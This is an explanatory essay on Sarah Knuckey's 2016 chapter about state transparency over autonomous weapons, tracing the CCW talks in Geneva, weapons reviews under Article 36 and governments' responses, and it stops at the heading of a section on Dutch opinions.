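# Sarah Knuckey's 2016 chapter on transparency about autonomous weapons

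## What is the chapter, and what debate did it join?

In *Autonomous weapons systems and transparency* (2016), a 21-page book chapter, the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey argued that people need detailed information about autonomous weapons and how armed forces use them to settle whether the weapons comply with the law of war. Governments hold most of that information. She proposed that states immediately begin discussing what they should disclose, to whom and why, without first agreeing whether to ban or regulate the weapons.

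Transparency here means that a government discloses information about its weapons to others. Writers on military AI also say that the machine itself should be transparent, meaning that its own commanders can understand and predict how it works. That is a separate subject, which comes up in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI.

When Knuckey wrote the chapter, lawyers were disputing whether autonomous weapons could ever obey the rules on attack. Her summary of the chapter says that assessments on both sides relied largely on "a forecast of future facts" about how sophisticated the technology would become, where armed forces would use it, and how well states would control it. Firmer evidence would come only once states built the weapons, and hardly anyone but those states would have it. That left open how outsiders would learn that a government had automated the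 decision to attack, and how states would check each other's compliance if they one day agreed on a ban. Knuckey wrote that these questions "have not yet been debated".

### The weapons

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A drone that flies itself to a map reference is not an AWS if a distant pilot picks the target and fires. UN talks have historically focused on AWS, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, though the governments' expert group worked for years without adopting a formal definition. UN documents usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Selecting a target and attacking it are known as the critical functions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) review ethical and legal objections to machines performing them without human involvement.

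By this definition, some AWS are old. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, cites the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo of 1943 that used microphones to detect German submarines and steer towards their sound. A broad definition also covers several weapons mentioned in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025): missiles that home in on radar transmitters, automatic point-defence systems and many loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Campaigners had in mind a more capable weapon, described in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, that would work unsupervised for long periods in messy and changing surroundings, attack several kinds of target and possibly learn as it went. The same article concedes that the contrast is artificial, because autonomy comes in degrees.

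Knuckey's case depends partly on which weapons count as AWS. If homing torpedoes count, states in 2016 already had decades of test results and engagement records they could have shared, but if only more capable machines count, there was little to disclose yet. Knuckey called AWS developments "nascent", which suggests that she was thinking mainly of the more capable machines. The book's editors, Bhuta, Beck and Geiß, similarly treated AWS as a possibility that nobody had yet realised in their conclusion, *Present futures* (2016). That view is now out of date, as increasingly autonomous systems have been used widely in the Russo-Ukrainian war. In September 2026, campaigners also pointed to growing reports of AWS on the battlefield (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

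### The law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, had no rule specific to autonomous weapons when Knuckey wrote. It governs them through requirements that apply to all attacks, whatever the weapon. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, lists these requirements as distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so a gunner may fire on a tank but not on the tractor in the next field. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. For example, an army may not flatten a full apartment block to kill one sentry. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. If commuters cross a bridge by day and only army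 lorries cross it by night, a commander who can wait should strike at night.

Critics of AWS say that computers lack the judgement that distinction requires, and that some of the weapons would behave too unpredictably for anyone to take proper precautions. Both claims are partly empirical. Whether a given weapon can tell a tank from a tractor depends on its sensors, the weather and what else is in the field, so legal reasoning alone cannot settle it. SIPRI (2023) separates the prohibition on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from the prohibition on the indiscriminate use of other weapons. An outsider could in principle judge the first from a weapon's design and test results, but would need a record of actual attacks to judge the second. Knuckey's summary covers both when she says that a conclusive assessment would need information about an AWS "as developed or used".

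Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires every state party that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's own lawyers and technical staff conduct this check, called a weapons review, before the state fields the weapon. Lawyers generally think that customary international law imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol, including the United States, the most important of them for this subject.

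The results of Article 36 reviews usually stay secret. Article 36 does not require states to publish them, and no international body receives or approves the reviews. A thorough review would also contain the information armed forces guard most closely, such as test data and the conditions in which the weapon fails. In May 2014 Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* recorded long-standing concern that outsiders do not know which governments conduct reviews, or by what process. Just Security is an online forum on national security law, and Knuckey is one of its founding editors.

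### The talks in Geneva

The debate that the Just Security report described took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. The treaty consists of a framework text and five protocols, and states can add more. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists this flexibility as one of the treaty's attractions. Campaigners had in mind the precedent of 1995, when states used a CCW protocol to ban blinding lasers pre-emptively.

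Autonomous weapons systems (AWS) got onto the diplomatic agenda quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote in *Report on Activities* (2014) that 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject for the first time by the end of that year. On 15 November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They decide by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped it.

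The meeting ran from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 countries attended by the UN's count. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. Many more states supported "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people must keep real control over the use of force, though the United States doubted whether the phrase could serve as the main guide and Pakistan thought it did not go far enough. A few governments made vague statements that seemed designed to keep their options open. Wareham noted that no government openly said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, but without some way to check, listeners could not tell whether any such programmes existed.

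The legal session illustrates Knuckey's point about forecasts. All three invited scholars argued that existing law was sufficient, and that armed forces would comply with it better by using autonomous weapons than by relying on human soldiers with existing weapons. In *Meaningful deliberation*, an editorial written during the meeting, Acheson (2014) reported other experts' reply that neither claim was certain and that both relied on assumptions about technology that might not arrive. China raised a more practical problem, that states could hardly review these weapons without knowing what they were reviewing. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly observed in *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that governments were unsure what they needed to know to make responsible policy.

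Delegates did touch on transparency when discussing weapons reviews. Australia, Germany, Mali, Switzerland and the United States affirmed that carrying out reviews was important. Germany wanted greater transparency about them, and several other states proposed exchanging good practice. Pakistan objected that each state reviews its own weapons, whereas the problem called for a multilateral answer. In *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, called reviews useful but not a comprehensive response. It added that reviewers would first need a shared understanding of what human control requires.

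Knuckey's remark that nobody had yet debated her questions needs a small qualification. A handful of states had asked for more openness two years before the chapter came out. But they were discussing how to conduct a review, a much narrower question than what governments should reveal about the weapons themselves or their use in war. Her description, "minimal attention", seems fair for that wider question.

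A second informal meeting followed in April 2015, with over 90 states present, and a third in April 2016. By then 67 countries had set out their views in a multilateral forum, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). Knuckey's chapter appeared that August, while the talks were still informal. In December 2016 the treaty's members decided to set up a formal body to take over the subject, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017, according to Lawfare. In September 2026 the GGE ended a three-year round of work with a final report that Human Rights Watch called significantly watered down, though a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

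### From drones to autonomous weapons

Knuckey came to the subject from investigating killings. According to Just Security's profile of her, she began advising the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions in 2007. She joined Columbia Law School in July 2014 to direct its Human Rights Clinic, and the school's announcement, *International Human Rights Lawyer Sarah Knuckey to Join Law School Faculty* (2014), already listed new weapons technologies and transparency norms among her research interests. She also had a tie to the campaign side of the autonomous weapons debate through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which names her as its independent legal adviser in *Sarah Knuckey*.

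The clearest forerunner of the chapter is *The Long-Term International Law Implications of Targeted Killing Practices*, a January 2013 article that Knuckey wrote with Heyns, the rapporteur. They examined American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere, but facts they needed for their legal analysis were often missing. In an armed conflict of this type, for example, a person who belongs to no regular army is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and the US government had published little or nothing to show that the people it killed were doing so. Estimates of total deaths in Pakistan ran from 2,593 to 3,387, and estimates of civilian deaths ran from 472 to 885. The civilian range is too wide for anyone to apply the proportionality rule with much confidence. Heyns and Knuckey attributed the uncertainty partly to the difficulty of reporting from the region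 and partly to American secrecy.

They therefore asked the government to disclose who had died, what facts officials had relied on to choose them, whether the strikes had killed civilians, and what procedures existed to keep the strikes within the law. They argued that no one could determine whether the strikes were legal without this information. Leaks to journalists had filled some gaps, but in their view leaks were no substitute for official statements and cooperation with investigators.

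In the last pages of the article, Heyns and Knuckey turned to autonomous weapons. They observed that a technology is hard to regulate once states are using it, and urged governments to address weapons that might one day select human targets on their own before that happened. Knuckey had made the same plea at a conference on drones in Washington in April 2012. The 2016 chapter combines this wish to act early with the demand for facts, and seems to have grown out of the drone work. In the drone debate, a government was withholding facts it already had. Most of the facts about autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so Knuckey could ask states to settle what they would share before any of them had a particular strike to defend.

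### The book

The chapter is the eighth of fifteen in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Cambridge University Press collection edited by Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck and three other legal scholars. The book grew out of a workshop at the European University Institute on 24 and 25 April 2014, less than three weeks before the first Geneva meeting. Heyns wrote the opening chapter. Knuckey's chapter is in the fourth part, on risk, transparency and legal compliance, alongside Dan Saxon's study of the Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

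The contributors held a range of views on autonomous weapons systems (AWS). At one end, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) held in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* that AWS are unlawful. At the other, Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, treated the removal of the human from the loop as inevitable and asked how to manage it. Knuckey's proposal can appeal to both sides, because enforcing a ban would require a way to detect violations, and a state that deployed the weapons lawfully would need a way to show that it had done so.

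## What should states disclose about autonomous weapons, to whom and why?

Knuckey asked what a lawyer would need to know to decide whether autonomous weapon systems are lawful, and who has that knowledge. She did not try to decide their legality herself.

### The argument from missing facts

Knuckey starts from lawyers' reliance on forecasts. Two lawyers who interpret the rules the same way can reach opposite conclusions because one expects a sensor that recognises a surrendering soldier and the other does not. Governments were divided in the same way at the second Geneva meeting, in April 2015. Wareham recorded that Pakistan was convinced the weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law, while Israel suggested that prudent use might even promote compliance. France, whose answer was closest to Knuckey's own, thought it too early to say because much would depend on the surroundings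 in which states used the weapons.

Forecasts have another weakness as evidence. As the book's editors point out in *Present futures*, people make predictions about technology partly to influence what others do now. A government that wants a weapon has a motive to predict that it will be accurate, and a campaigner against the weapon has a motive to predict that it won't be.

A firm verdict therefore requires facts about how a particular weapon was built or used. The government that owns the weapon should have many of these facts before the weapon enters service. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes what American policy required before fielding an AWS: a legal review, checks of the hardware and software, realistic operational tests, and established training and doctrine. Legal reviewers who find a fault can list corrections for the developers to make, so the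 government's records may also show what was wrong with an earlier version. Outsiders see little of this. Ian Anthony of SIPRI told the 2015 meeting that his institute had found limited public information on the development of AWS, but that this did not mean the information did not exist.

No clear rules oblige governments to share what they know about autonomous weapons. Knuckey wrote that weapons development and the use of lethal force lack a "well-defined transparency architecture". For example, the law requires weapons reviews but lets states keep the results secret. She concluded that states should begin to discuss transparency "directly and systematically".

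Knuckey's argument does not cover every legal objection to AWS. She focused on the rules for how armed forces conduct hostilities, where accuracy and circumstances matter a great deal. Lieblich and Benvenisti base their case against the weapons on a duty to exercise discretion, and better test data would not obviously answer it. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects governments to use AWS in law enforcement as well as in war, and police use would call for different facts. Human rights law generally allows police to kill only when necessary to protect life, so an investigator would have to find out whether the police needed to shoot anyone at all, as well as whether the machine hit the right person.

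### Her questions and her framework

Knuckey raised questions about detecting automated targeting and checking compliance, and asked whether existing institutions and norms for transparency would be adequate. Investigators can learn something from wreckage and videos of strikes, but neither is likely to show whether a person approved the attack. According to Wareham, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said at the 2015 meeting that it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allows meaningful human control. The owner would have to open the weapon to examiners, and a later software update could make their finding out of date. A single software setting may be the only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's consent and one that does not. States that wanted to enforce a ban would therefore probably need continuing records, such as logs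 of each operator's approval, as well as inspections. A ban might thus require more intrusive disclosure than a legal opinion on a single weapon would.

Knuckey's framework separates three questions that the word "transparency" combines: what kinds of information are disclosed, who discloses it to whom, and why. Separating them is useful because a government can easily refuse a general demand for transparency by replying that its test data are secret. That is a good reason not to publish the data, but a poor one for withholding them from a parliamentary committee that meets in private.

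Knuckey named three interests that norms for sharing information should serve. The first is the lawful development and use of weapons, because outsiders who can see the facts can catch violations and press for corrections. The second is democratic legitimacy, since voters and legislators can hardly approve or reject what they do not know about. The third is states' own strategic and security interests. Sharing can serve these because a state that knows roughly what its rival has deployed is less likely to assume the worst, though governments usually cite security as a reason for secrecy.

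A year after the chapter, Knuckey's clinic at Columbia and the Sana'a Center wrote *Out of the Shadows* (2017), which addresses similar questions about American drone strikes and raids. It stresses disclosure to the families of those killed, who are easy to forget in a discussion among governments. The report argues that officials prolong a family's suffering when they neither acknowledge nor explain a strike. The Geneva Academy, introducing an event on the report, likewise listed redress for victims alongside oversight by the public and the international community. Families have a claim to an explanation even if everyone else is satisfied that the strike was lawful, and this claim fits only loosely under Knuckey's three interests.

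### An illustration: a munition that hunts radars

Suppose, to take an example that is not Knuckey's, that an army buys a loitering munition that attacks radar emitters. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of military radars, and dives onto the source when it finds a match. Nobody approves the particular target, so the munition is an AWS. The army holds at least four kinds of information about it, and the case for sharing each kind depends on who is asking.

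| Fact | Who might receive it | Interest that supports sharing | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weapons review took place | Parliament, other states, the public | Lawful development; democratic legitimacy | It may reveal that the weapon exists |
| The method of the review | Parliament, allies, other states; an outline for the public | Lawful development | It may hint at conditions nobody tested |
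| Error rates in tests | A parliamentary committee in closed session; allies fighting alongside | Lawful use; security | An enemy could use them to design decoys |
| Records of strikes | Parliament, the state where the strike took place, victims' families; the public after a delay | Lawful use; democratic legitimacy | They may reveal tactics and positions |

The easiest thing for a state to disclose is that a review took place. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes something close to this for offensive operations that could harm civilians. The government would tell the legislature that it had conducted an internal review and what the review concluded about proportionality, but would keep the evidence secret. The paper's precedents include the closed sessions of the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already handles classified material.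 The paper also acknowledges a serious gap in the proposal, which is that the executive would have to notify the legislature only after making a certain finding of its own, so it would never owe the notice if it never made the finding.

The radar-hunting munition could similarly go without a new review if the army called it an upgrade of an old missile. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines who must review weapons that use AI and what they must review. A parliament would need to know how its own government answers those questions to learn much from a statement that "a review took place".

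A description of the method would tell parliament more, and could show whether the reviewers considered civilian radars at all. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) called it "welcome and necessary" for states to share their review procedures, although it thought national reviews insufficient to deal with AWS. A description of the method should also stay accurate for longer than a test result. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes innovation at the front in Ukraine as so fast that it strains American policy on weapons reviews. If engineers change the munition's signal library every few weeks, an error rate measured in the spring may no longer apply by the summer.

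Error rates are also easy to misread. Suppose that in tests the munition mistakes a civilian radar for a military one 2% of the time. That rate predicts no such mistakes over a desert front with no civilian radars, but about one over a port with 50 radars on ferries, fishing boats and the harbour tower, provided that those radars resemble the ones in the tests. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* says more generally that one should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given user operates it, not whether it is reliable in itself. A committee that received only the 2% figure would therefore learn little unless it also knew the test conditions and the sort of place where the army meant to use the weapon. Allies have a more immediate reason to ask, because the munition might mistake one of their radars for an enemy's.

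There may be no good record of a strike to disclose. The munition destroys itself in the attack, and there is no pilot to question afterwards. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that the absence of people makes accountability in war harder. Unless the munition transmits what it detected before it dives, investigators may never learn why it selected that target. Disclosure is therefore worth discussing while engineers are still designing the weapon and deciding what it will record.

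The same paper recommends that states disclose the broad capabilities of their AWS and where they have deployed them, to reduce the risk of an arms race. In this case, a state would tell a rival that the munition exists, that it attacks radars and roughly where it is in service. The rival would not need the error rates. Even this limited disclosure could prompt the rival to build its own weapon, so the security rationale seems more speculative than the other two.

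### Does needing the facts create a duty to share them?

Even if every step of Knuckey's argument is right, it does not follow that governments owe anyone the facts. A man's neighbour cannot tell whether he has paid his taxes without seeing his bank statements, but the man does not owe them to the neighbour, though he may well owe them to the tax office. A government has a duty to disclose only if the person who needs the facts is entitled to judge, which depends on the relationship between them and the rationale for disclosure.

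Parliaments have the clearest claim to disclosure, because they vote the money for the weapon and answer to the people in whose name the army uses it. Victims' families also have a strong claim, but to an account of one strike, not to the weapon's full test records. Other states have a weaker claim. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law, and some lawyers read this as giving every state a stake in how the others fight, but the phrase does not mention test data. When the reason for disclosure is strategic, it looks more like a bargain than a duty, and governments will disclose only if they expect to gain. According to Wareham, Russia told the 2015 Geneva meeting that countries developing the technology were unlikely to be open about it because of commercial interests and competitive advantage. That is a reasonable prediction about what rivals will tell each other,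 but it does not explain why a government should refuse to inform its own parliament in closed session.

Knuckey asked what kinds of information "(if any)" governments should share, and she proposed a dialogue and a framework for conducting it. She did not propose treaty text or claim to have established a duty to disclose. She therefore needed to show only that the question matters and that states had neglected it, and the missing facts do show this. Because her conclusion is so modest, a government could accept all her premises, join the talks and decide to share almost nothing.

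Her argument is also less useful to someone who opposes AWS on moral grounds. In 2015 Greece asked delegates to suppose that the weapons could comply fully with IHL. Even then, it was uncomfortable with letting machines make life-and-death decisions, though it doubted that this discomfort would be enough to produce new binding rules. Anyone who shares the Greek view will not change their mind because the munition's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. In her talk at the same meeting, Knuckey herself said that transparency would help countries base their discussions on evidence but would not by itself answer the ethical and legal questions.

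Even so, a moral opponent needs some of the facts. Someone who objects to machines that kill without a human decision needs to know whether an operator must approve the munition's dive, and perhaps only the army and its suppliers know that. Human Rights Watch (2015), which wanted a ban, asked states to disclose what autonomy their existing weapons had, how people kept meaningful control over decisions to kill, and how the weapons differed from fully autonomous ones. It added that this would be an important step but not a sufficient response to the danger.

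## How did states, campaigners and scholars respond to the case for transparency?

Knuckey presented her case to governments on 17 April 2015, the last day of the second CCW expert meeting, in a session that Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists as "Transparency and the way ahead". Her chapter came out almost sixteen months later, so the delegates and campaigners who replied that day were responding to her talk and its theme, not to the published text.

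### The session of 17 April 2015

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the meeting, had circulated a paper some weeks earlier. Its questions included whether there should be a mechanism to monitor how states acquire autonomous weapons. UNIDIR also held a lunchtime event on transparency the day before Knuckey spoke.

Knuckey shared the panel with Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology and Ian Anthony of SIPRI. According to Wareham, Knuckey listed the benefits of transparency, which would let countries base their discussions on evidence, but said it would not fully answer the ethical and legal questions. Anthony suggested that each country create a focal point to collect information systematically, that governments consult one another more than once a year, and that they begin with the critical functions of weapons already in service.

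The UN disarmament office's page on the meeting, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, lists written texts from van den Hoven and Anthony but none from Knuckey, so Wareham's account is the main record of what Knuckey said. Wareham wrote it for a coalition that wanted a ban, partly from notes that campaigners took in the room. She mostly paraphrased, so her account is a more reliable guide to the direction of each government's position than to its wording.

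Ten states spoke after the panel, and only two clearly welcomed the idea of transparency. Germany suggested that, as a first step, the CCW could give countries a framework for national policies to further transparency. Sweden favoured more information sharing and offered to work with others on proposals such as the focal point. Poland raised controls on arms transfers and the exchange of best practices, and Australia asked Knuckey a question. The other six had doubts. China, India, Belarus and Russia all called the subject premature, while Cuba and Sierra Leone wanted to know what the weapons were before discussing what to reveal about them.

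Biontino nevertheless opened the next part of the day by noting "widespread" calls to focus on transparency. That is hard to reconcile with the exchange that had just ended, or with Wareham's own count of "a handful" of states. Biontino's public summary of the week, in UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), did not mention transparency. "Widespread" fits better if he was including weapons reviews, since governments were more willing to talk about their review procedures than about their weapons. That afternoon Canada asked for transparency about reviews, the Netherlands wanted a process in which states would examine each other's, and Switzerland hoped for agreed best practices. The United States proposed that states agree by November on a document setting out a review process for all weapons.

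### Should talks about disclosure wait?

The four governments that called the subject premature did not all give the same reason. China said few developing countries were in the room, so it was difficult to know what the majority thought. Russia said the subject was not fully defined and discussing it would only involve delegates in "hypothetical situations". Cuba proposed that states first reach a common understanding of the technology, its development and its use, and only then discuss transparency.

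The chapter answers this directly, though Knuckey may not have written it with the session in mind. She argued that discussions of transparency "should not wait until AWS substantive debates further mature", or until states had settled on a response to the weapons. States should hold them alongside the legal, ethical and strategic debates. Otherwise, she warned, they risked developing autonomy without any norms for sharing information about it.

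States disagreed about whether it was time to define autonomous weapons, which Cuba wanted to do before turning to disclosure. Cuba's order seems sensible, since a government cannot report on a class of weapons without knowing which weapons belong to it. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the debate on LAWS at the CCW*, reviewed what delegations had said about a definition in 2014. China thought the talks would reach no meaningful conclusion without a clear one. France called it "difficult and premature" to define the weapons at that stage, and the United States called it "imprudent if not impossible". Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 also thought it too early, because the exercise would narrow the discussion to technical matters. The CCW decides by consensus, and the expert group that later took over the subject worked for years without adopting a definition, so Cuba's order would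 have delayed disclosure for years.

Governments also need information to define autonomous weapons. By 2015 France was proposing to distinguish them from automatic weapons by their predictability. An automatic weapon operates in structured surroundings and does what its operator expects, whereas an autonomous one can function in open and changing surroundings, where its actions are somewhat unpredictable. Outsiders could hardly apply this test without knowing how a weapon had behaved in trials, and its owner holds those results. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, an account of preparations for the treaty's 2016 review conference, similarly observed that a working definition would require further exchanges of information.

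Cuba's objection is stronger against a duty to report than against talks. Boulanin quotes a 2011 British military document that reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that would "in effect be self-aware" and understand a situation as well as a human does. The Pentagon uses the ordinary definition of an AWS and applies it even to weapons that an operator can override. The American definition would probably include the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but the British one would not. If a treaty had required reports on "autonomous weapons" and left each state to interpret the term, Britain could truthfully have reported that it had none. Britain told the 2015 meeting that it had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but if it was using its own definition, this ruled out only machines that nobody knew how to build.

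Talks can avoid much of this difficulty by discussing one function at a time, as Anthony proposed. A government can describe which steps of an attack the Phalanx performs unaided, and how the crew can stop it, without deciding how to classify the gun. This would also address Russia's complaint about hypothetical situations, because the Phalanx exists. Finland similarly suggested that afternoon that it might be better to concentrate on certain critical functions than to speculate about future technology. Knuckey's timing argument therefore seems right about discussions and voluntary statements, but states would need the agreed terms Cuba wanted before they could bind themselves to regular reports.

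Her answer to China was weaker, because talks that start immediately include only the states already present. But a state that will never build these weapons has more reason than most to want others to disclose theirs. The World Council of Churches had remarked the day before that the meeting had heard very little from states "on the receiving end". Although that is a good reason to bring more of them to Geneva, it is a rather weak reason to leave transparency off the agenda until they arrive.

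### Would it legitimise the weapons?

India called transparency important but warned that discussing it alone would legitimise the production of autonomous weapons. Rules for reporting on a weapon can give the impression that owning it is acceptable as long as the owner follows them. Cuba and Pakistan, which both wanted a ban, voiced a wider fear that the CCW debate as a whole might legitimise the weapons.

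States can disclose weapons without approving of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its members to declare their stocks so that inspectors can verify their destruction. Knuckey likewise asked how states would assure compliance if they prohibited autonomous targeting, so her proposal leaves room for a ban. It also meets India's objection as literally worded, because the objection depended on the word "solely" and she wanted the two discussions to proceed together.

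Ghana took almost exactly this position. It had said the day before that states must ban the weapons before anyone fully developed them, and on the Friday it supported further talks on transparency and weapons reviews as part of an "overall drive" towards a convention.

India's worry applies more strongly to the document that the United States proposed. The Americans said the document would not endorse autonomous weapons, would only require a review by any state considering them, and was an interim step. But any member of the forum could block the next step, so the interim one could last a long time. Meanwhile, a state could cite its compliance as proof that it was acquiring the weapons responsibly. India may have wanted to keep every outcome open, including the one it warned about, since it was not among the nine states that Boulanin listed as supporting a ban and was cautious about setting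 up a formal expert group.

### Would governments tell the truth, or anything at all?

Russia's prediction that competition would keep the weapons' developers quiet is harder to answer, and Knuckey's argument about timing does little to answer it. Manufacturers most want to hide a weapon's design while it is still in development, when there is no wreckage for outsiders to study. At most, early talks can set expectations before a government has a failure to hide.

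Statements at the meeting show how little information outsiders had. No state said that it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel explicitly kept open the possibility of acquiring them, while Canada, France, Japan and Britain each said that they had no plans to. Germany said it was common ground that no states "seem to be" developing such weapons, but delegates had no way to confirm this.

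Governments probably stayed silent partly out of secrecy and partly because many had no settled policy to reveal. For his paper, Boulanin interviewed representatives of eleven countries, including France, Germany, Russia and the United States, and none seemed willing to go beyond what their government had already said in public. Other states declined an interview because their positions were still at an early stage. Delegations generally admitted that they were still learning, and only Britain and the United States had published official policy documents on the weapons. Germany's modest suggestion of a framework for writing national policies makes sense for countries without a settled policy, though it would not have revealed much about the few with advanced programmes.

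The campaign group Article 36 (2015) saw the same weakness. It told the meeting that a focus on transparency was useful, but that only states' actual disclosures would show how robust a response it was. Earlier that week, it had complained that few states complied with the duty to review new weapons and that those reviews lacked transparency. Knuckey's case is weakest against this objection. Talks would still have some value if they forced governments to refuse in public, because other states can learn something from a government's refusal even to confirm that it reviews its weapons.

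### Transparency instead of a ban

Campaigners mainly feared that governments would settle for transparency. Human Rights Watch called greater transparency "a laudable goal" but "not nearly enough" to deal with the weapons. It wanted governments to be more open about their research and development and their views on a ban, and said it could support a new multilateral mechanism for transparency. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2015) considered transparency and better reviews crucial but insufficient, "especially given the challenges to its effective realization". Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate, warned against limiting the CCW to transparency and weapons reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had not called for a ban, similarly said that efforts to encourage national reviews were no substitute for states considering the limits of autonomy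 together.

The disagreement was about priorities, and none of this contradicts what Knuckey had told the same delegates that morning. States had spent nine days on autonomous weapons in two years. Human Rights Watch asked for three to four weeks of formal work in 2016, with a ban and meaningful human control at the top of the agenda. It accepted transparency and reviews only as elements of a broader mandate, and noted that a small number of states had suggested a mandate confined to those two subjects. Discussing transparency alongside other subjects is easy to agree to when there is plenty of time. With five days of talks a year, a morning on disclosure leaves less time for other subjects, and governments that dislike the idea of a ban have good reason to fill the programme with disclosure.

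The campaign group Article 36 argued for disclosure in a way that might have eased the conflict. It wanted states to explain how they kept meaningful human control over the weapons they already had, and it expected the answers to lead to a ban. For example, if several states reported that an officer approves every missile their ships fire, delegates could identify that approval as what a fully autonomous weapon would lack and write a rule requiring it.

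States' answers could also support the use of autonomous weapons. A navy might report that its Phalanx guns have for decades selected and hit incoming missiles while a sailor only watched, and that this has worked well. Some delegates would conclude that machines can safely select targets, at least at sea and against other machines. Anyone who wants a discussion based on evidence has to accept this risk, and a campaigner already certain that the weapons are wrong has less reason to take it than Knuckey did.

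Transparency remained a minor theme. Reaching Critical Will reported that Biontino again stressed the importance of information sharing in 2016. It also reported that some states considered existing weapons reviews inadequate for autonomous weapons.

### Scholars

On the panel, Van den Hoven urged engineers to build ethical values into weapons from the design stage, because he thought it unrealistic to expect machines to make the moral assessments that people do. If accountability is one of those values, his proposal gives some support to Knuckey's argument about timing, since it is another reason to discuss early what a weapon should record. ICRAC welcomed his approach but replied that engineers work within policies that states define, and that states should therefore require human control in a binding treaty.

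A few months before Knuckey's chapter appeared, Boulanin recommended something like her dialogue on a smaller scale. The European Union had no clear position on autonomous weapons because its members did not share one, and he proposed that it give them a structured framework for sharing information. Allies have fewer secrets to keep from each other than rivals do, so this might avoid part of Russia's objection. But Boulanin wanted to help governments form their views and narrow their differences, whereas Knuckey wanted outsiders to be able to judge whether a weapon was lawful.

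There is less evidence of how people responded to the published chapter than to the talk. In November 2018 Cambridge University Press published a review of the whole collection edited by Bhuta and colleagues, but a review of fifteen chapters and the book's citation count are both poor evidence of how readers received any one chapter. It is unclear how much later scholars have used Knuckey's framework, or whether any of them has responded at length to her argument about timing.

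## What have states disclosed since about developing and reviewing these weapons?

Since 2016, some governments have become more open about how they review new weapons, but very few publish what their reviews found. Outsiders still rely heavily on journalists to learn how armed forces use AI in war.

### Procedures and findings

Nobody knows exactly how many states review their weapons. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 put the number of states with a known review process at under thirty. That count is now ten years old and may be too low. These states include Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. By 2016 only six states had outlined their procedures in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, all briefly.

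Governments have explained more about their weapons reviews since 2016. The Netherlands and Switzerland gave the GGE a paper in 2017 on how national reviews work and why they are useful, and SIPRI produced a compendium on reviews that December. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, two in Sydney and one in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts presented their national practices.

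Almost all of what states have disclosed concerns procedure. The campaign group Article 36 observed in 2016 that when states called for openness about reviews, they usually meant the process and the staff it requires, and tended to leave out the conclusions. A government that publishes its procedure for reviewing a weapon like the radar-hunting munition tells outsiders that lawyers and engineers examine such weapons before the army buys them. If it also publishes its finding, outsiders might learn that the lawyers approved this one for use over open desert but not near a port. Only the finding shows what the government thinks the law allows, since two governments with identical procedures could reach opposite findings.

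The most useful results to share would be those of reviews that reject a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had recommended that states consider telling others when a weapon fails its review. The campaign group saw no evidence that any state had done so, or that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. The lack of evidence that reviews have stopped a weapon proves little while the results stay secret, because outsiders can't distinguish a ministry that quietly drops a bad design from one that approves everything.

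### The Dutch opinions

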